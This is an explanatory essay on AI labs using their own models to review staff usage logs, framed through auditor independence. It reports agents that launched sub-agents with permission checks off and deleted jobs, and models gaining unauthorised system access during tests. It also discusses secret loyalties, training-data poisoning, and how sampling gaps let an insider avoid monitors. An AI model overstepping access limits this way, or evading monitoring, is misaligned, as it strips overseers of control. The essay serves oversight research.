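# Using a lab's own frontier model to review its developers' usage logs

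## Usage logs, AI reviewers and what independence requires

Staff at AI labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, make heavy use of their own lab's models to write code, analyse experiments and prepare data for the next model. They also hand whole tasks to agents, which are models that work through software tools with little supervision. A usage log records what an employee, or an agent acting for them, asked a model to do and what the model did. Some labs now have an AI model, usually their own, read these logs and flag staff behaviour that people should look into.

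Some of the people whose logs the model reads can retrain it, rewrite its instructions or decide who sees its alerts. The review could therefore work well against most of a lab's staff but do very little against these few, who may be the most important people to monitor.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, defines "internal deployment" as the use of a model inside the company that developed it. The report points out that the most advanced systems will exist inside labs first, and that the versions insiders use may have different safeguards and permissions from the public versions. (Here, an insider is anyone with legitimate access inside the lab, including executives.) It also acknowledges that outsiders know little about how labs organise internal deployment.

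### From log to decision

A lab's usage log might hold the account name, the time, the model version, the text of each request, any attached files, the model's replies and, for an agent, every command it ran and the output. This is much more than most companies record about their staff. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of computer system safeguards from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates ordinary event logging from the "session audit", which captures the content of what a user does and can include keystrokes and file transfers. A lab that keeps full usage logs is in effect running a session audit on all its developers all the time, whereas NIST expects organisations to switch session audits on in well-defined situations, such as suspicion of a particular person, because they can slow systems down. NIST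 also expects organisations to consult lawyers and privacy officials about these audits.

A lab's usage logs would be too long for people to read in full. Suppose an invented lab, Tarn, has 1,000 technical staff who each start 20 agent sessions a day. If each session contains 30,000 words of requests, code and command output, the logs grow by 600 million words a day. A person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours can read 120,000 words, so Tarn would need 5,000 full-time readers, or five for each member of its technical staff. Even if the volume were a tenth of that, it would need 500.

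The usual answer to this problem is what NIST calls audit record reduction, in which software condenses raw logs into a form that analysts can use, without altering the original records or their order. An AI reviewer is a model instructed to read usage logs and flag those that people should look at. It is a more ambitious version of the same thing, because it makes something closer to a judgment where older filters match patterns.

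At Tarn, an engineer might have an agent add 4,000 documents to the training data for the next model. The logging system stores the session. That night the AI reviewer receives it, with instructions on what counts as concerning and a line about the engineer's job, and returns a score from 0 to 10 with a short reason. Suppose the score is 8, because the documents all show an assistant deferring to one named person and the engineer's assigned work is on speech recognition. Any score of 7 or more becomes an alert. A security analyst checks the relevant part of the log, then closes the alert, asks the engineer for an explanation or escalates to the head of security, who can take it to the lawyers, the chief executive or the board.

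Whoever sets the alert threshold also decides how much misconduct anyone at Tarn will hear about. If 0.5% of Tarn's 20,000 daily sessions score 7 or above, the analysts get 100 alerts a day. At 15 minutes each, those alerts take 25 hours to review, which is enough work for three people. Raising the threshold so that only 0.1% of sessions trigger an alert cuts the work to five hours, which one person can do.

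Reading sessions one at a time will also miss some misuse. Some of it looks just like legitimate work. For example, finding a security hole is the first step in both patching and exploiting it. Other misuse may show up only as a pattern over many sessions. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, therefore recommends that labs review patterns of activity, with each user's role and duties as context. It recommends this after-the-fact review in addition to refusals by the model and real-time monitoring.

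### Why senior insiders matter most

Forethought also makes the main argument for worrying more about a lab's leaders than its junior staff. Anyone trying to seize power has always needed many people to cooperate, and those people can refuse. AI that outperforms top human experts in areas such as strategy, weapons design and hacking would weaken that check. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems that obey only them. They could train a model to have a secret loyalty, so that it covertly serves a particular person or group but otherwise behaves normally. Or they could keep the strongest capabilities for themselves.

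Exclusive access matters for usage logs because a chief executive could demand unrestricted use of the best models with no monitoring, on the grounds that monitoring slows the work down or creates legal liability. Forethought thinks employees would struggle to prevent this. Secret loyalties matter for the reviewer because it is itself a model that insiders trained. In April 2025 Forethought judged that it would be very difficult to give a prominent model a secret loyalty without anyone noticing, partly because of the amount of technical work involved. Automated AI research makes this easier, because a leader could have AI systems do the work with few humans around to notice. One compromised generation of models could then pass the loyalty on to the next. The report concludes that the most significant threat comes from insiders, especially senior executives, and that security has to hold against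 even the most senior of them.

Stix and colleagues similarly worry that power could accumulate inside a lab without anyone outside detecting it. They propose tiered access to internal models and two dedicated oversight bodies, which would rely on technical monitoring and human review.

It is unclear how strong this argument is, because it relies on incentives and scenarios and concerns systems much more advanced than those of early 2025. An obvious objection is that a leader powerful enough to attempt a coup could switch off the log review first. Forethought accepts that a leader could remove many of the safeguards it proposes, but replies that a cheap, well-established safeguard is hard to remove without a justification that other powerful people can contest. It adds that many would-be usurpers are opportunists, who would take power if given an easy chance but would not plan for it. This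 second reply seems stronger. It also suggests that the review should be hard to change unnoticed, because it still deters a chief executive who would have to dismantle it openly, but probably not one who could quietly adjust it.

The problem remains even if the coup scenario is implausible, because lesser misconduct by leaders, such as skipping a safety test the lab had promised to run, would appear in the same logs. Internal auditors already plan for misconduct by their bosses. Under the Institute of Internal Auditors' *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024), a head of audit who learns that a senior manager has breached the organisation's ethical expectations should report it to the board, and should take a concern about the board's chairman to the whole board.

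### What auditors mean by independence

Auditors distinguish independence of mind from independence in appearance. *Independence*, a chapter of the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) auditing standards, defines independence of mind (often called independence in fact) as the state of mind that lets someone do an audit without influences that compromise their professional judgment. It defines independence in appearance as the absence of circumstances that would lead a reasonable and informed third party to conclude that the auditor's integrity, objectivity or scepticism had been compromised. The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA, 2025) defines both in nearly the same words.

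"State of mind" has to be adapted to apply to a model. A workable version is that the reviewer is independent in fact if two people with the same duties and the same log would get the same score, and the resulting alert would reach someone able to act on it, whatever either of them wanted. Outsiders can't observe this directly, so the appearance of independence matters a great deal. If they learn that a chief executive can rewrite the reviewer's instructions without leaving a record, an absence of alerts about that executive shouldn't reassure them, even if the instructions were never rewritten.

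The self-review threat, the risk that people will fail to judge their own earlier work properly, is the concept that fits AI labs most closely. GAO's examples include an audit organisation that designs a management system and then reports on how well it works. The IIA presumes that an internal auditor's objectivity is impaired for any activity they were responsible for in the previous 12 months. IESBA adds that an accountant may face a self-review threat when using technology that drew on their own or their employer's expertise or judgment. A lab that reviews its staff with its own model is always using technology of this kind. The people whose judgments shaped the model are among those it assesses, and where a log records an agent's work, the model may be reviewing the output of a copy of itself.

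The comparison with human auditors is imperfect. A model earns no fee and has no personal ties to the training team, so the self-interest and familiarity threats that GAO also lists mostly don't apply. But a lab can directly modify a model to change what it detects, which no one can do to a human auditor. Both GAO and IESBA count the threat of replacement over a disagreement as a danger to independence. People tend to ask why when a company drops its auditor after a dispute, but they may not ask when a lab replaces its reviewer with a newer model, because the change looks like an upgrade.

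In computer security, the equivalent idea is separation of duties. Two controls are relevant here, both unchanged in the current release of NIST's catalogue, 5.2.0 (NIST, 2025). Under AC-5, an organisation divides functions among different people so that abusing the system takes collusion. In particular, the staff who administer access to a system do not also administer its auditing. AU-9 requires organisations to protect audit records and audit tools from unauthorised access, change and deletion. One enhancement to AU-9 lets only a subset of privileged users manage the logging because, NIST explains, people with privileged access who are also the subject of an audit may inhibit the audit or modify its records. The same concern applies to AI labs. Other enhancements put the records on a physically separate system, require two people to approve a deletion, and restrict privileged users to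 read-only access.

NIST counts the programs an organisation uses to conduct audits as audit tools, so an AI reviewer seems to qualify. If it does, AU-9 covers the reviewer's weights (the numbers learned in training that determine how a model behaves) as well as the log files, and anyone who can retrain the reviewer has write access to an audit tool.

### Five control points

The review has five control points, which are parts that someone can alter, and each is something to ask a lab about. Four of them correspond to GAO's examples of undue influence on auditors. The fifth, control over the model itself, has no real counterpart among human auditors.

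1. Who controls the model? A person with access to training could change the weights so that the reviewer passes over certain people or topics. A person who runs the servers could load a different checkpoint, which is a saved copy of a model's weights at one moment.
2. Who controls its instructions? One added line that puts "executive strategy work" out of scope might achieve more than weeks of retraining. In a human audit this would be interference with the scope or the procedures.
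3. Who controls the logs it sees? Exempt accounts, tools that record nothing and deleted entries all keep sessions away from the reviewer. The equivalent for auditors is outside interference in which transactions they examine.
4. Who controls its alerts? This covers the threshold, the list of people who receive alerts, and the power to close a case. GAO lists the authority to overrule what an auditor's report says.
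5. Who controls its budget and continued operation? Reading 600 million words a day costs money. A lab could cut the budget until the reviewer sees one session in ten, or shut the whole thing down. Restrictions on funds and threats of replacement both appear on GAO's list.

Good answers to four of these questions do not make up for a bad answer to the fifth. If the logs omit the chief executive's account, the reviewer cannot see what that account does, even with a sound model, strict instructions and prompt alerts, and a test of the reviewer would find nothing wrong. The control points also differ a lot in how much effort it takes to interfere with them and how many people would see it. Editing an instruction file takes a minute, while retraining a model usually involves a team and leaves traces in code and data.

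### Who can change what at Tarn

Suppose Tarn uses its newest internal model as the reviewer. The training engineers prepare the data and code used to train it. The head of security writes the instructions, runs the log store and receives the alerts. The chief executive appoints the head of security and sets spending. The board appoints the chief executive, approves the annual budget and meets four times a year.

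| Control point | Training engineer | Security head | Chief executive | Board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Yes, through training data and code | Chooses which checkpoint runs | By order | Only through the chief executive |
| Instructions | No | Yes | By order | Only through the chief executive |
| Logs | Only by working outside logged tools | Yes | By order, including an exemption for their own account | Only through the chief executive |
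| Alerts | No | Yes | By order | Only through the chief executive |
| Budget and operation | No | Proposes a figure | Yes | Approves the yearly total |

The problems in the security head's column are the easiest to fix. One person controls the instructions, the logs and the alerts, which AC-5 is meant to prevent. Tarn could give the log store to an infrastructure team, have a second team handle alerts, and require two signatures for any change to the instructions.

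The training engineer is a harder case than their rank suggests, because even a junior engineer can have access to the model. Forethought suggests having several people review all the code that goes into a model, dividing the stages of development among different teams, and taking a digital fingerprint of the weights straight after training. The fingerprint is a short code computed from the weights (a hash), and the lab keeps copies of it in several safe places. If anyone swaps or edits the weights later, the code no longer matches. The fingerprint can't detect a bias that was already in the model when someone took it, so the protection against a training engineer depends mostly on colleagues who read the code and the data.

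None of these repairs changes the chief executive's column. Separation of duties works by making abuse require collusion, and it assumes that no one person can instruct everyone involved. At Tarn, the infrastructure team, the alerts team and the second signatory all work for the chief executive, who can instruct them without needing to conspire with them.

Giving orders does carry a risk, since each order creates a witness who might object, resign or talk to a journalist. This is probably the most important protection that a lab's log review has today against the lab's own leadership, and it doesn't appear in the table. Forethought expects automation to weaken it. If agents run the log store and triage the alerts, an order to exempt an account may have no human witness.

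### Independent of whom?

Whether a reviewer is independent depends on who is under review. If that person is a junior employee on the product team, with no access to the model or the logs, an ordinary security team can be independent enough. GAO similarly considers internal government auditors, who work under management, structurally independent for internal reporting if, among other conditions, their head answers to the organisation's top leadership or its governing body, reports results to both, and sits outside the unit under audit.

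If the person is the chief executive, no one at the company is outside the unit. GAO calls it a structural threat when an audit function sits in the reporting line of the area it audits, and every Tarn employee reports directly or indirectly to the chief executive. A more capable security team or model would not change that.

A board could close part of the gap by receiving alerts about executives directly, as the IIA would have a head of audit report them, and by protecting the reviewer's budget from the people under review. These measures would change two rows of Tarn's table. They would do much less for the other three, because part-time directors cannot check for themselves whether the model in use is the one that was tested, whether its instructions have changed since, or whether the logs are complete. They would have to ask the chief executive's staff. If the chief executive also dominates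 the board, even direct alerts achieve little.

GAO's conditions for external audit bodies in government show what fuller independence would require. The audited organisation cannot abolish the auditor or interfere with the scope, timing or reporting of its work, and must give it access to records. For Tarn, this means a party outside the company would hold several of the control points, or at least be able to check them without relying on the company's word. More than one outside party would probably be needed. GAO holds that an auditor who runs an organisation's ongoing monitoring loses independence, because monitoring is part of management's job. An outside body that ran the AI reviewer day to day would therefore need someone else to audit it.

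## How AI labs already use their own models to watch internal activity

AI labs already use models to read large volumes of internal records, mostly to catch other models misbehaving. Much less is public about using them to review staff. A reviewer built to catch disobedient agents may miss dishonest employees, because an agent that faithfully helps a dishonest employee looks well behaved.

The 2025 LessWrong essay *AI companies' unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks* argued from public materials that labs mostly did not monitor the AI they used internally, even though unreleased models were writing security-critical code and analysing safety tests. It recommended that labs at least log all internal use of their most capable models, analyse the logs afterwards for signs of scheming (a model covertly pursuing its own goals), and follow up on worrying patterns. More ambitiously, it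 proposed real-time control, which could stop an action before it did damage. The essay focused on deceptive AI and barely discussed dishonest staff. It also advised readers to assume that a lab can't see all its internal use unless the lab says otherwise, which is still a sensible default.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has described its monitoring in some detail. Its February 2026 Risk Report has sections on automatic "offline" monitoring of Claude Code, its coding agent, and on monitoring of proposed code changes. Offline monitoring means a model reads the record of an action afterwards, so it can raise an alarm about the action but can't prevent it.

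### How Anthropic's monitoring works

According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on Anthropic's August report, the company was using two Claude models to monitor internal activity as of 15 July 2026. One of them, Claude Opus 4.6, read other models' output, including their written reasoning, but not the requests that led to it. For the most common agent scaffolds (the software that connects a model to its tools), it read all output that included extended reasoning. Elsewhere, it read 5% of the output that included extended reasoning and showed signs of tool use.

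Claude Opus 4.8 also read requests and output together, but much more selectively. It reviewed 25% of the cases in which a common coding agent might do something impactful, 0.2% of other internal traffic with signs of tool use, and, inconsistently, 0.02% of all traffic. It also reviewed whatever Opus 4.6 had flagged. About half of the text passing through agent scaffolds reached Opus 4.8, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the report.

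Automated filters then cut common false alarms by a factor of about 185, though Mowshowitz notes that in two cases they also removed most of the genuine problems. A summarising tool picked out the most concerning actions. Researchers in AI control, which studies how to limit the damage a misaligned model could do, read about 50 cases a week and escalated some of them.

With these sampling rates, an insider could greatly reduce the chance of review by choosing a less common tool, without tampering with the reviewer or the logs. If requests are selected independently, someone who takes ten impactful actions through a common coding agent has a 94% chance that Opus 4.8 reads at least one of them along with the request behind it. For someone who sends ten tool-using requests by a less common route, and does nothing that Opus 4.6 flags, the chance is 2%.

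Anthropic may since have closed part of this gap. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) reported that offline monitoring had expanded to most other forms of internal agent use of its frontier models. The post gave no new sampling rates, so it is hard to tell how much monitoring of the less common routes changed. It also said Anthropic was building controls to stop employees from "accidentally running agents with weaker mitigations". These are useful, but they may do little against someone with the access to weaken the safeguards on purpose.

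Some of Anthropic's safeguards already work in real time. The most autonomous internal agents run either in sandboxes (isolated computing environments) or under classifiers that check their actions, and a model reviews changes to infrastructure code before they take effect. Anthropic also built a classifier for its internal tests that looks for attempts by a model to break out of its test environment. If it detects one, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. For agents, Anthropic now does most of the minimum recommended in the 2025 essay and parts of the more ambitious version.

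The volume of material is also less of an obstacle than it was. After Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts for similar cases. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts it flagged. At 20,000 sessions a day, Tarn's staff would take about 15 months to produce 9.2 million transcripts. The comparison is rough because transcripts vary in length, but a lab that can run a review this large would struggle to argue that it can't afford to review its executives' accounts.

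### What these monitors would notice about staff

Anthropic's monitors look for agents that seriously violate the user's wishes, deceive the user or sabotage the assigned task. They also look for agents that weaken the company's security or AI safety more broadly, try to escape observation, or contribute to any of eight routes to catastrophe. The first three tests judge the agent by what the user wanted, so an obedient agent passes them even when the user is doing something wrong.

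The other tests could still catch a dishonest employee. Tarn's agent did exactly what the engineer asked when it added 4,000 documents that taught the next model to defer to one person. But poisoning the training data of future models is one of the eight routes, so Anthropic's monitors would probably flag a session like this if they read it. Opus 4.6 would find it harder than Opus 4.8 to work out whose idea it was, because it isn't shown the request. The case would then go to researchers who specialise in misbehaving models. It is unclear what they would do if a colleague or their boss turned out to be responsible.

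The gaps in coverage matter more for senior people. Anthropic leaves some non-coding use out of offline monitoring, although it logs most of that use, and it skips steps in which a model calls no tools. Mowshowitz objects that a model could plan or try to persuade a user in those steps. The same objection applies to people, because a chief executive could ask a model how to sideline the board and the model could advise them without calling any tools. If Anthropic logged the conversation, someone with a reason to look could find it later.

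The monitoring does not cover every employee. In an incident Anthropic disclosed in August, an employee whose AI use the company did not log gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted many jobs. The security blogger points out that Anthropic learned about the agents from the damage, not from its monitors. The company believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this because it has no record.

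Nothing suggests that the employee did anything malicious, and the missing logs may have had an ordinary explanation. Still, a dishonest insider would want an unlogged account with access to sensitive resources, and one existed at a lab with fairly extensive monitoring. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping their permission checks. At the time of the August report, its offline monitoring still didn't cover every employee or all use of sensitive clusters.

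Anthropic also acknowledged that there were some simple ways to disable its monitoring, which it described only in the unredacted version of the report. A staff member at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking the system in February and March 2026 and found several new weaknesses, none as severe as those Anthropic already knew about. Anthropic was somewhat reassured that its models did not mention the known weaknesses when asked to guess the most important ones. This is little reassurance about staff, since the people who build and maintain the monitors presumably know where the weaknesses are.

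Anthropic has used a model to check people's usage in at least one case. From May 2025 to April 2026, around 50,000 people working for outside data vendors exchanged about 133 million messages with Claude without the classifiers that normally block help with biological weapons. The setting that turned off the classifiers also turned off the record of what they would have flagged. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 review the transcripts it had kept. Apart from authorised testing, the model flagged 62 transcripts, and the company found no evidence of concerning misuse in them.

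In this case the lab's own model did review human behaviour, but only in a one-off search for a single kind of misuse. The people under review were contractors who had no say over the model, its instructions or what happened to its findings, which makes them about the easiest group for a lab to review independently.

### "Eyes on everything"

Anthropic plans to extend this kind of review to its own staff. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap, last updated in October 2026, sets a target of 1 January 2027 for moving towards an "eyes on everything" state. The company aims to keep comprehensive, central records of all its critical AI development work and have AI analyse them for security threats and for concerning behaviour by insiders, "both human and AI". One stated reason is to make sure that no insiders, attackers or the models themselves have manipulated the training of its models.

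This goes well beyond what the 2025 essay asked for. It names staff as a subject of review, and it covers development activity in general, not just conversations with a model. It would also bring together records such as an engineer's agent sessions and their changes to training code, making it easier to review patterns of activity, as Forethought recommends.

The public description leaves out most of what an outsider would need to judge the reviewer's independence. It doesn't name the model that will do the reading, although Anthropic's existing monitors are all versions of Claude. It also omits who will write the instructions, who will receive the results and whether executives' records will be included. Which records are reviewed could also depend heavily on the meaning of "critical". Training runs and changes to model weights would surely count as critical development work, but a chief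 executive's private use of the best model for company strategy might not. Some of these details may be in the unredacted roadmap, which goes to all full-time employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with a role in Anthropic's governance.

It is also unclear how close Anthropic is to finishing. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, describes roadmap goals as public targets that the company will grade itself on, not hard commitments. The October update reported progress on several other goals, including a prototype that checks which weights produced an output, but gave no progress report on this one. In August, Mowshowitz judged that the company was not very close to completing the set of measures that includes this goal.

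According to the same update, Anthropic used to run an oversight process on a representative sample of the data and rewards from the later stages of training, to check whether they fitted its constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave. It stopped doing this routinely because the process found nothing that existing reviews weren't already catching. That is a fair reason to drop a test for ordinary mistakes, but a weaker one for dropping a test for deliberate manipulation, because manipulation should be rare and the culprit would try to get it past the existing reviews.

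### OpenAI's search for leakers

In February 2026, Stephanie Palazzolo of The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's security staff use a special version of ChatGPT to look for the sources of leaks. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, when a news article about the company's internal affairs appears, the security team gives the text to the model, which can search internal documents and employees' Slack messages and email. The model reportedly then identifies files or channels that contain the published information and shows who had access to them.

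The account comes from a single unnamed source, and it is unclear whether the tool has ever identified a leaker. The Decoder speculates that the tool may be based on an internal data-analysis agent that OpenAI engineers had recently presented.

If the account is accurate, the tool is narrower than an AI reviewer because it starts from a known leak instead of scanning everyone's activity all the time. It is also more intrusive, because it reads private messages between colleagues, whereas a usage log only contains what people ask a model to do. Its output needs careful handling, because if 300 people could open a leaked document, a list of them isn't evidence against any particular person.

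The security team also chooses which articles to investigate, so the team and anyone who can instruct it have control over who comes under suspicion. An executive who briefed a journalist could appear in the results like anyone else, but if the executive had approved the disclosure or could discourage the search, the team might never run it.

Leak-hunting could also weaken one of the few existing checks on a lab's leaders, which is that staff who receive an improper order might tell a journalist. Staff are less likely to do this if they think the company's model will search their messages the next morning. The same access to staff records could help a lab catch misconduct by its leaders or help those leaders find the person who reported it, depending mostly on who can run searches and who sees the results.

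### Whom each system covers

| System | Whom it watches | Model that reads | Who gets the results | Includes executives? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's offline monitoring, mid-2026 | Mainly agents | Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.8 | AI control researchers | Unclear; covers "most internal users" |
| Anthropic's review of vendor traffic, 2026 | Outside contractors | Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic, team unclear | No |
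| Anthropic's "eyes on everything", due 1 January 2027 | Agents and staff | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| OpenAI's leak search, reported February 2026 | Staff | A special version of ChatGPT | Security team | Unclear |

The last column matters most for independence, and it contains no clear yes. Anthropic has at least addressed the question in principle. Its Responsible Scaling Policy includes recommendations for the whole industry once AI can automate most AI research or greatly speed it up. Developers should then be able to argue convincingly that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access would get little help in causing a catastrophe. Anthropic expects this to require controls or monitoring that restrict employees "up to and including the company's CEO", as well as the most privileged technical staff. It also says developers need to account for unauthorised changes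 to models.

That passage describes almost exactly the people whom a lab's own reviewer is worst placed to watch. But it is one of the recommendations for the industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following unilaterally and unconditionally. In its own plan, Anthropic promises to use AI to analyse logs for concerning behaviour by insiders, but doesn't mention the chief executive. It has also made separate commitments meant to keep it in line with the recommendations if it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

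In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, which covers the protection of model weights, to exclude all sophisticated insiders. Previously it had excluded only highly sophisticated ones working under the influence of a state. The August 2026 Risk Report kept sophisticated insiders out of scope, and Anthropic said that no frontier developer could yet defend against attackers at that level. The standard is about theft, but someone with the skill and access to steal weights unnoticed might also be able to alter the weights of a model used as a reviewer.

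Anthropic makes some commitments depend on its competitors, and its general reason is that a lab which slows down alone may let less careful labs take the lead. That argument is reasonable for pausing development or for security measures that take years to build, but it seems much weaker for reviewing the chief executive's usage logs. Anthropic already has the models and much of the software, and adding a few dozen senior accounts would cost very little. The main drawbacks would be that executives have less privacy and freedom of action, and a lab could decide to accept those without waiting for its rivals.

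## Who sets the reviewer's instructions, exemptions and alerts

A lab that added its executives' accounts to the review would still have to stop anyone from quietly removing them. Someone could make the reviewer useless against particular people by changing its settings, even if its weights were exactly the ones the lab tested. The main settings, most of which are a few lines of text in a file, are the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives with every log, including what counts as concerning), the alert threshold, the list of exempt accounts, and the lists of who receives alerts and who can close them.

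A prompt can exempt someone from review without naming them, which makes the exemption harder to spot than one on an exemption list. For example, a lab might instruct its reviewer to flag any model use that the company hasn't authorised. This works for most staff, but the chief executive decides what the company authorises, so almost nothing the chief executive does would count as unauthorised.

The description of each user's job is also a setting. The reviewer needs it to tell legitimate work from misuse. But if an executive's description reads "may use any system for any business purpose", a reviewer that follows its instructions will give low scores to sessions it would flag for anyone else.

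The scope of a search can also leave out relevant records. When Anthropic looked for cases of its models reaching real systems during cybersecurity tests, its first search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic found these transcripts, which contained a fourth incident, in August 2026 only because staff were gathering transcripts to share with METR. The omission was apparently an honest mistake, but outsiders could not have distinguished it from a deliberate one.

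### Five accounts out of 2,000

A lab twice the size of Tarn would have 2,000 staff and 100,000 sessions a day. If the reviewer flagged 0.1% of sessions, it would raise 100 alerts a day. Exempting the five most senior executives, who are 0.25% of the staff, would remove about one alert every four days, assuming they use models about as much as everyone else and trigger alerts at the same rate.

| Daily figure | No exemptions | Five executives exempt |
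|---|---|---|
| Sessions read | 100,000 | 99,750 |
| Average number of alerts | 100 | 99.75 |
| Share of read sessions flagged | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Executives' sessions read | 250 | 0 |

Only the last row reveals the exemption, and a lab that publishes totals would probably leave that row out. The number of alerts also varies by chance. If alerts arise independently, the daily count will often be ten above or below the average, so nobody would notice the loss of a quarter of an alert per day. Telling an average of 99.75 from an average of 100 with reasonable confidence would take more than 17 years of daily totals, if those were the only data. (The average of *n* days has a standard error of 10/√*n*, which shrinks to half of the 0.25 difference only when *n* reaches 6,400.) Even this assumes that nothing else changes, but every new model or round of hiring would shift the average by far more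 than 0.25.

The sessions the reviewer doesn't read belong to the people with the most power, but they make up only 0.25% of the total. The lab could also truthfully report that its reviewer reads 99.75% of all sessions, which sounds like excellent coverage.

Separate figures for senior accounts make an exemption much easier to detect. At the average rate, the five executives should produce about 91 alerts a year, so a year with none would be very unlikely to happen by chance. Even if they used models a tenth as much as everyone else, the chance of a year without alerts would be roughly 1 in 9,000. These figures would not reliably expose a partial exemption, such as an alert threshold of 9 for executives and 7 for everyone else, because a low count might just mean the executives behave well. A more direct test is to plant an invented log of obvious misconduct under an executive's account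 and check whether it triggers an alert.

### The changes to Grok's prompt

The best-known case of someone altering a deployed model's instructions involves Grok, xAI's chatbot. xAI said that at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt for the version of Grok that answers users on X. IT-Online, which quotes xAI's statement, reports that the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and broke xAI's internal policies.

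Users noticed the change within hours. heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* describes Grok making false claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. When asked about this, Grok said its prompt required it to accept the claim as real and to reflect it in replies even to unrelated questions, according to *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing "white genocide" into conversations*. A chatbot's account of its own prompt is weak evidence, and xAI didn't disclose the exact change.

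xAI published its explanation on 16 May. It already had a review process for prompt changes, and whoever made this one had got around it. Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025) notes that the company did not name the person. This was also the second such incident in three months. In February Grok had briefly censored some sources, and xAI had blamed that on an unauthorised change too, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

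After the May incident, xAI began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, a code-sharing site, so the public could comment on every change. It also promised extra checks to stop employees from editing the prompt without review, and a 24-hour team to catch bad answers that its automated systems miss.

Outsiders caught the May change to Grok's prompt because the public uses Grok and the clumsy edit produced strange answers. They would not catch a similar change to an AI reviewer, because only a few security staff see its output and an instruction to overlook a subject would show up only as fewer alerts. Publishing the reviewer's prompt would help somewhat, but readers would still have to trust that it was the one in use.

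xAI's new checks are meant to stop unauthorised changes, in which employees go around the company's rules. If a chief executive orders a change and the usual people approve it, the change is authorised, and such checks would let it through.

### FTX's exempt account

FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022, shows how much damage a single exempt account can do. Its customers could trade with borrowed money. If the safety margin in a customer's account fell below a set level, software automatically sold the customer's positions. FTX promoted this "auto-liquidation" to regulators and the public as a way to limit risk, but exempted Alameda Research, a trading firm in which FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, held a 90% stake.

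Alameda's account carried an "Allow Negative" flag in FTX's code, according to the *Consent Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2024) in a case brought by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US derivatives regulator. The flag exempted the account from liquidation and let it withdraw unlimited digital assets even when its balance was below zero. Alameda also had a $65 billion borrowing limit. The public did not learn that Alameda could withdraw virtually unlimited assets until December 2022, after FTX collapsed. Both companies agreed to the main facts when they settled the case.

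The CFTC's *Amended Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief* (2022) alleges that executives wrote the exemptions into the code at Bankman-Fried's direction. It also alleges that when Alameda once reached its borrowing limit, he had them raise the limit to a level Alameda was unlikely ever to exceed.

Most of the detail about how the exemptions worked comes from the case against Nishad Singh, FTX's director of engineering. The CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief and for Civil Monetary Penalties* (2023) alleges that Singh created the allow-negative function in 2019 and that other executives later extended it to Alameda. Singh knew of business reasons for at least some of Alameda's special access, since the firm performed several core functions for the exchange. The code exempted Alameda from liquidation in several ways, some of them redundant, so an engineer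 who removed one might not have ended the exemption.

In mid-2022 Singh allegedly moved about $8 billion of Alameda's liabilities to a customer account that was not readily identifiable as Alameda's. That account had the exemption too. Anyone who searched FTX's records for Alameda's name would have missed both the debt and the exemption. An AI lab's exemption list could have the same weakness if an executive can run agents through a shared or renamed account.

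In May 2022 Bankman-Fried told Congress that the software was "safe, tested and conservative", according to Cyprus Mail's *How a secret software change allowed FTX to use client money* (2022). He did not mention that it exempted Alameda. Statistics on how many risky accounts the software had closed would not have revealed the exemption either. The trouble became public when the news site CoinDesk reported on a leaked Alameda balance sheet.

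At FTX, as in log review, the people who describe the safeguard to outsiders may also control who is exempt from it. The comparison is imperfect, because FTX's exemption let Alameda take the money directly, while an exemption from log review only hides what someone does.

Exemptions can also spread without dishonesty. Outside contractors used Claude without its biological-weapons classifiers for eleven months because of a flag intended only for internal use, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Anthropic's first Risk Report, published during that period, did not treat the contractors' platforms as a source of risk. The company said the discovery made it more likely that it had other, similar problems it didn't know about.

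### Who may close an alert

A correct alert has no effect if the person who receives it dismisses it. Anthropic has reported this happening with its training environments, the automatically scored practice tasks it uses to train models. A badly built environment can reward cheating, so automated monitors flag suspect environments and a person rules on each flag. Anthropic says that by spring 2026 new environments were arriving faster than its systems could vet them. It froze changes for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments in use.

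Anthropic found that human reviewers had in some cases dismissed flags as false positives when the environments really were flawed, and those environments stayed in training longer than they should have. It didn't report how often this happened or why. Workload is a likely reason, and reviewers who had seen many false alarms might also have come to expect them.

None of those reviewers had to accuse a colleague of misconduct, let alone their boss. A security analyst with an alert about the chief executive has the same workload and a strong personal reason to accept an innocent explanation. A wrongly closed alert would be hard to spot afterwards because most of the other 99 alerts that day were probably closed correctly.

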